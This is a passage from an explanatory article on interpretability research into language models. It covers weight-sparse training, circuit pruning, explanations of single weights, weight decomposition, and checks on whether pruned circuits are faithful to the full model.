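2. In every weight matrix, keep a fixed share of the weights, chosen by absolute value, and set the rest to zero.
3. Repeat these steps, steadily lowering the share until it reaches its target halfway through training.
4. Hold the share constant for the second half.

In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

The rule is the same as in magnitude pruning, but because it applies after every training step, a weight that was set to zero can become nonzero again. Suppose a matrix may keep two of its four weights, which are 0.50, 0.03, 0 and 0. AdamW changes them to 0.49, 0.01, 0.02 and −0.005. The two largest in magnitude are now 0.49 and 0.02, so the rule keeps the first and third weights and sets the other two to zero.

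Sparser models needed higher learning rates. Gao and colleagues set the rate in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of non-zero weights, so a model that keeps 1% of its weights trains at ten times the rate of a dense model. They also limited the size of the gradients, which they found essential for stability, and set about three-quarters of the activations to zero.

### Isolating the circuit for one task

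A circuit is a small set of connected parts that carries out one identifiable task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. They treat each neuron and attention channel as a node, along with each point where a block reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. Each non-zero weight is an edge between two nodes. To find the circuit for a task, they prune the trained model:

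1. Fix the weights and give every node an on-off switch.
2. Mean-ablate each switched-off node, using its average over the pretraining data.
3. Train the switches to minimise the task loss plus a small penalty for every node left on.
4. Adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

A small change to the number that controls an on-off switch usually doesn't flip the switch, so it provides no useful gradient. The training program therefore calculates gradients as though the switch were a smooth curve.

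Mean-ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, and mean-ablating only the circuit tests whether it is necessary. The model still did the tasks with the circuits alone and did them badly without them.

### How one model closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same applies to single marks. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in three steps:

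1. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to decide where to attend and the second neuron's output as the value to copy.
3. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its value. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative one makes a single mark more likely.

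For example, suppose the attention score is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 19 other tokens. The opening mark then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 19), or 89%, of the attention. If the second neuron gives +2 for a double mark, −2 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head's output is +1.77 for a double mark and −1.77 for a single mark.

This circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges connected to its two neurons and two attention channels. The other edges serve other purposes, and some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

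A second circuit counts how deeply nested a list is. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.02 over 100, so the unpruned model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, and so did ordinary dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction is better evidence for the circuit than the pruned model's low task loss, because the pruning did not optimise for it.

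### Smaller circuits at a high price

Gao and colleagues found that a sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, mostly reproduced this result on short stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but on a third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

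Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts text better. Longer training lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits bigger.

The main obstacle is that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of the same ability. This is partly because scattered zeros make it hard to use the chip circuits built for dense matrices. On an Nvidia H100, those circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion elsewhere on the chip. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also lists training instability as a limit of the method.

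### Explaining single weights

A weight may take part in several circuits, so explaining one circuit doesn't fully explain the weight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short rule could predict when a single weight matters in any text of the kind the model learned from. For each weight in a sample from the feed-forward blocks, their program did the following:

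1. It set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most.
2. It showed those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".
3. It scored each rule, chose the best and scored that one again on new text.

The score combines two checks. Let $L_0$ be the normal loss and $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight at zero everywhere. $L_f$ is the loss when the weight is active only where the rule holds, and $L_{\neg f}$ the loss when it is active only where the rule does not hold. The checks are

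$$\text{recovery} = 1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1-\frac{L_{\neg f}-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If the weight is active only where the rule holds, the loss is 2.3401, so recovery is 0.9. If the weight is active only elsewhere, the loss is 2.3409, so the inverse is 0.1. A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75 and the inverse is at most 0.25. It must also hold at no more than half of all positions, because a rule that always held would score perfectly without explaining anything.

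The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight counts only if its average score over ten new samples passes and is clearly above the noise.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
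| Pythia 70M, dense, varied text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract reports 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. Drori's two models are the cleanest comparison because they share a design and a dataset. Their pass rates on the strictest test are 9.6% and 1.5%. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the models stayed in the same order.

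Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the great majority of all weights in the sparse models have an explanation, but they count every zero as explained. In a model with 99% zeros, 99% of the weights would count as explained before anyone tested a rule. The non-zero weights are a better measure, and most of those failed the tests.

Some of these failures may come from the test itself. The rules are mostly based on one or two neighbouring words, so they can't describe, for example, a weight that matters only inside an open string. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The rates for dense models are probably also low because removing one weight from a dense model rarely has a measurable effect. A single weight may be too small a unit for explaining such a model.

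### Finding circuits in ordinary models

Several methods look for larger units in existing models. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, adds switches to the connections between a dense model's parts and optimises those switches, instead of testing connections one at a time. Selecting connections is more fine-grained than selecting nodes, because one later block may need a head's output while another doesn't. But the weights inside each part stay dense, so a short list of connections can still leave a lot to explain.

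Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons in ordinary models give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders. If so, circuits with few neurons may not require sparse training. This is compatible with Gao's 16-fold difference, which is a difference in the number of connections, because a circuit with ten neurons can still have tens of thousands of weights if each neuron connects to every channel.

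Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they replaced the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark with its signal for a single one and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker on a second task, and they describe the work as preliminary.

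### Splitting dense weights into parts

Weight decomposition rewrites each matrix of a trained model as a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

With vectors written as columns, each part measures the input along the direction $v_c$ and adds a multiple of $u_c$ to the output. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

A matrix can be decomposed in many ways, so each method needs a criterion for choosing one. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for a decomposition in which only a few parts are necessary for each token. A second network estimates which parts those are, and training penalises large numbers of them. The model's predictions must also stay about the same when the other parts are weakened or removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to change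 the predictions most.

Testing many combinations matters because parts can cancel each other out. If one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removes every supposedly unnecessary part at once would not detect them. Removing only one of the two would change the output by 5.

They applied this to a model with 67 million weights and four layers. Of 38,912 available parts, 9,972 ended up in use, and an average of 205 were necessary at each token. With all the parts active, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the necessary parts, it rose to 2.94, a level the original had reached after 12% of its pretraining. The decomposition also withstood only limited attacks. When the search for harmful combinations ran for 160 steps instead of 20, the difference between the decomposition's predictions and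 the original's rose from 0.83 to 25.3, on the same measure that distillation uses. The parts therefore describe the model only approximately.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each part to a feature in the activations and train the parts to reproduce the output of the matrix itself. To test whether the parts had clear meanings, they showed a language model four passages that activated one part and one passage that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with their parts and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, with parts from Bushnaq's method. Bushnaq and colleagues had found clear meanings in their own small model, so their method may not transfer easily to larger ones. However, this comparison comes from the developers of a competing method.

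In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each part connects to only a few inputs and outputs. When they replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, the loss was 3.90, and it fell to 3.44 after they fine-tuned the non-zero values. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights reached 3.45. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens and the sparse training used 2.9 billion, but the first figure leaves out the tokens that originally trained GPT-2. Both models were only about 68% sparse, far less than Gao's.

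To check whether the zeros were responsible for the small circuits, Yan and colleagues tried two exact factorisations without zeros. Both needed more connections to do the same tasks. This supports their explanation, but the measure favours sparse parts because every dense part counts as thousands of connections.

### When a circuit takes a different route

A pruned circuit can give the right answers in a way the full model doesn't. Drori found four signs of this in small sparse models:

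- **Nonsense tasks.** Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, "he" or "she", needed about 10.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token.
- **Changed roles.** One node was active for male names in the full model and for female names in the circuit.
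- **Different behaviour on new prompts.** Circuits that did well on the prompts used for pruning often failed on slightly different ones.

The last of these is the most damaging. The task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The pronoun should match the first name, but the two names in the pruning prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it could not have been using this shortcut. Yet many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that were almost always wrong on such prompts.

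Drori concludes that the pruning method is at fault, not sparse training. The experiments support this because the full models behaved sensibly. Drori also replaced switched-off nodes with zero rather than their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao's circuits have better support because setting their nodes to their average values damaged the full model, and one circuit predicted the model's mistakes. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which each supposedly irrelevant node takes the value it had on some other text instead of its average.

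Anyone judging a published circuit can look for these checks:

1. Repeat the pruning from several random starts and compare the circuits.
2. Test the circuit and the full model on prompts where two plausible rules give different answers.
3. Compare each node's activations in the circuit with those in the full model.
4. Keep the normalisation layers' scaling factors at the full model's values. Otherwise these layers can amplify a weak signal that happens to point the right way. This made Drori's circuits much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.
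5. Remove the nodes outside the circuit in many combinations, including harmful ones, as a reply to Drori's post recommends.
6. Prune for a nonsense task as well. If that circuit is about as small, the size of the real one means little.

### Why ordinary pruning is different

Ordinary pruning tries to preserve a model's output without separating its functions. A neuron with 4,096 inputs still has 2,048 after 50% pruning. Error compensation may even make the remaining weights harder to explain. In the earlier Optimal Brain Surgeon example, one weight rose from 1.0 to 1.54 to compensate for the removal of another, so it now combines the functions of both.

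Gao's comparison supports this distinction, since pruning a dense model for a single task left a circuit about 16 times larger than the sparse model's. This evidence is indirect because none of these studies examined a general-purpose model compressed with Wanda or SparseGPT. Running the single-weight test before and after such pruning would answer the question directly.

Adding sparsity after pretraining can still make a model easier to interpret if the model trains further under a suitable constraint. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune existing models so that each token attends to fewer others while performance holds steady. In its two-digit addition example, the resulting circuit is much smaller. The method removes connections between tokens instead of removing weights.

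### Small models and simple tasks

The clearest circuits come from small models and easy tasks. Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They chose three circuits to study because these looked simple, and each still took about a day of work. One circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, was only partly clear.

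Decomposition has reached larger models, but only one matrix at a time.

| Method | Largest complete model | Largest model with one matrix analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse training | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | – |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 67 million weights | – |
| Cao and colleagues | – | Qwen3 8B |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Qwen3.5 27B |

One matrix is a very small part of a 27-billion-weight model, and errors accumulate when a method replaces every matrix, as they did in GPT-2 Small, where the loss was 3.90. The bracket-counting mistake is more encouraging because it also appeared in dense models, so small sparse models may reveal mechanisms worth looking for in ordinary ones. It is still unknown whether more capable models do complex tasks in ways that people can describe simply, and Gao and colleagues accept that they may not.
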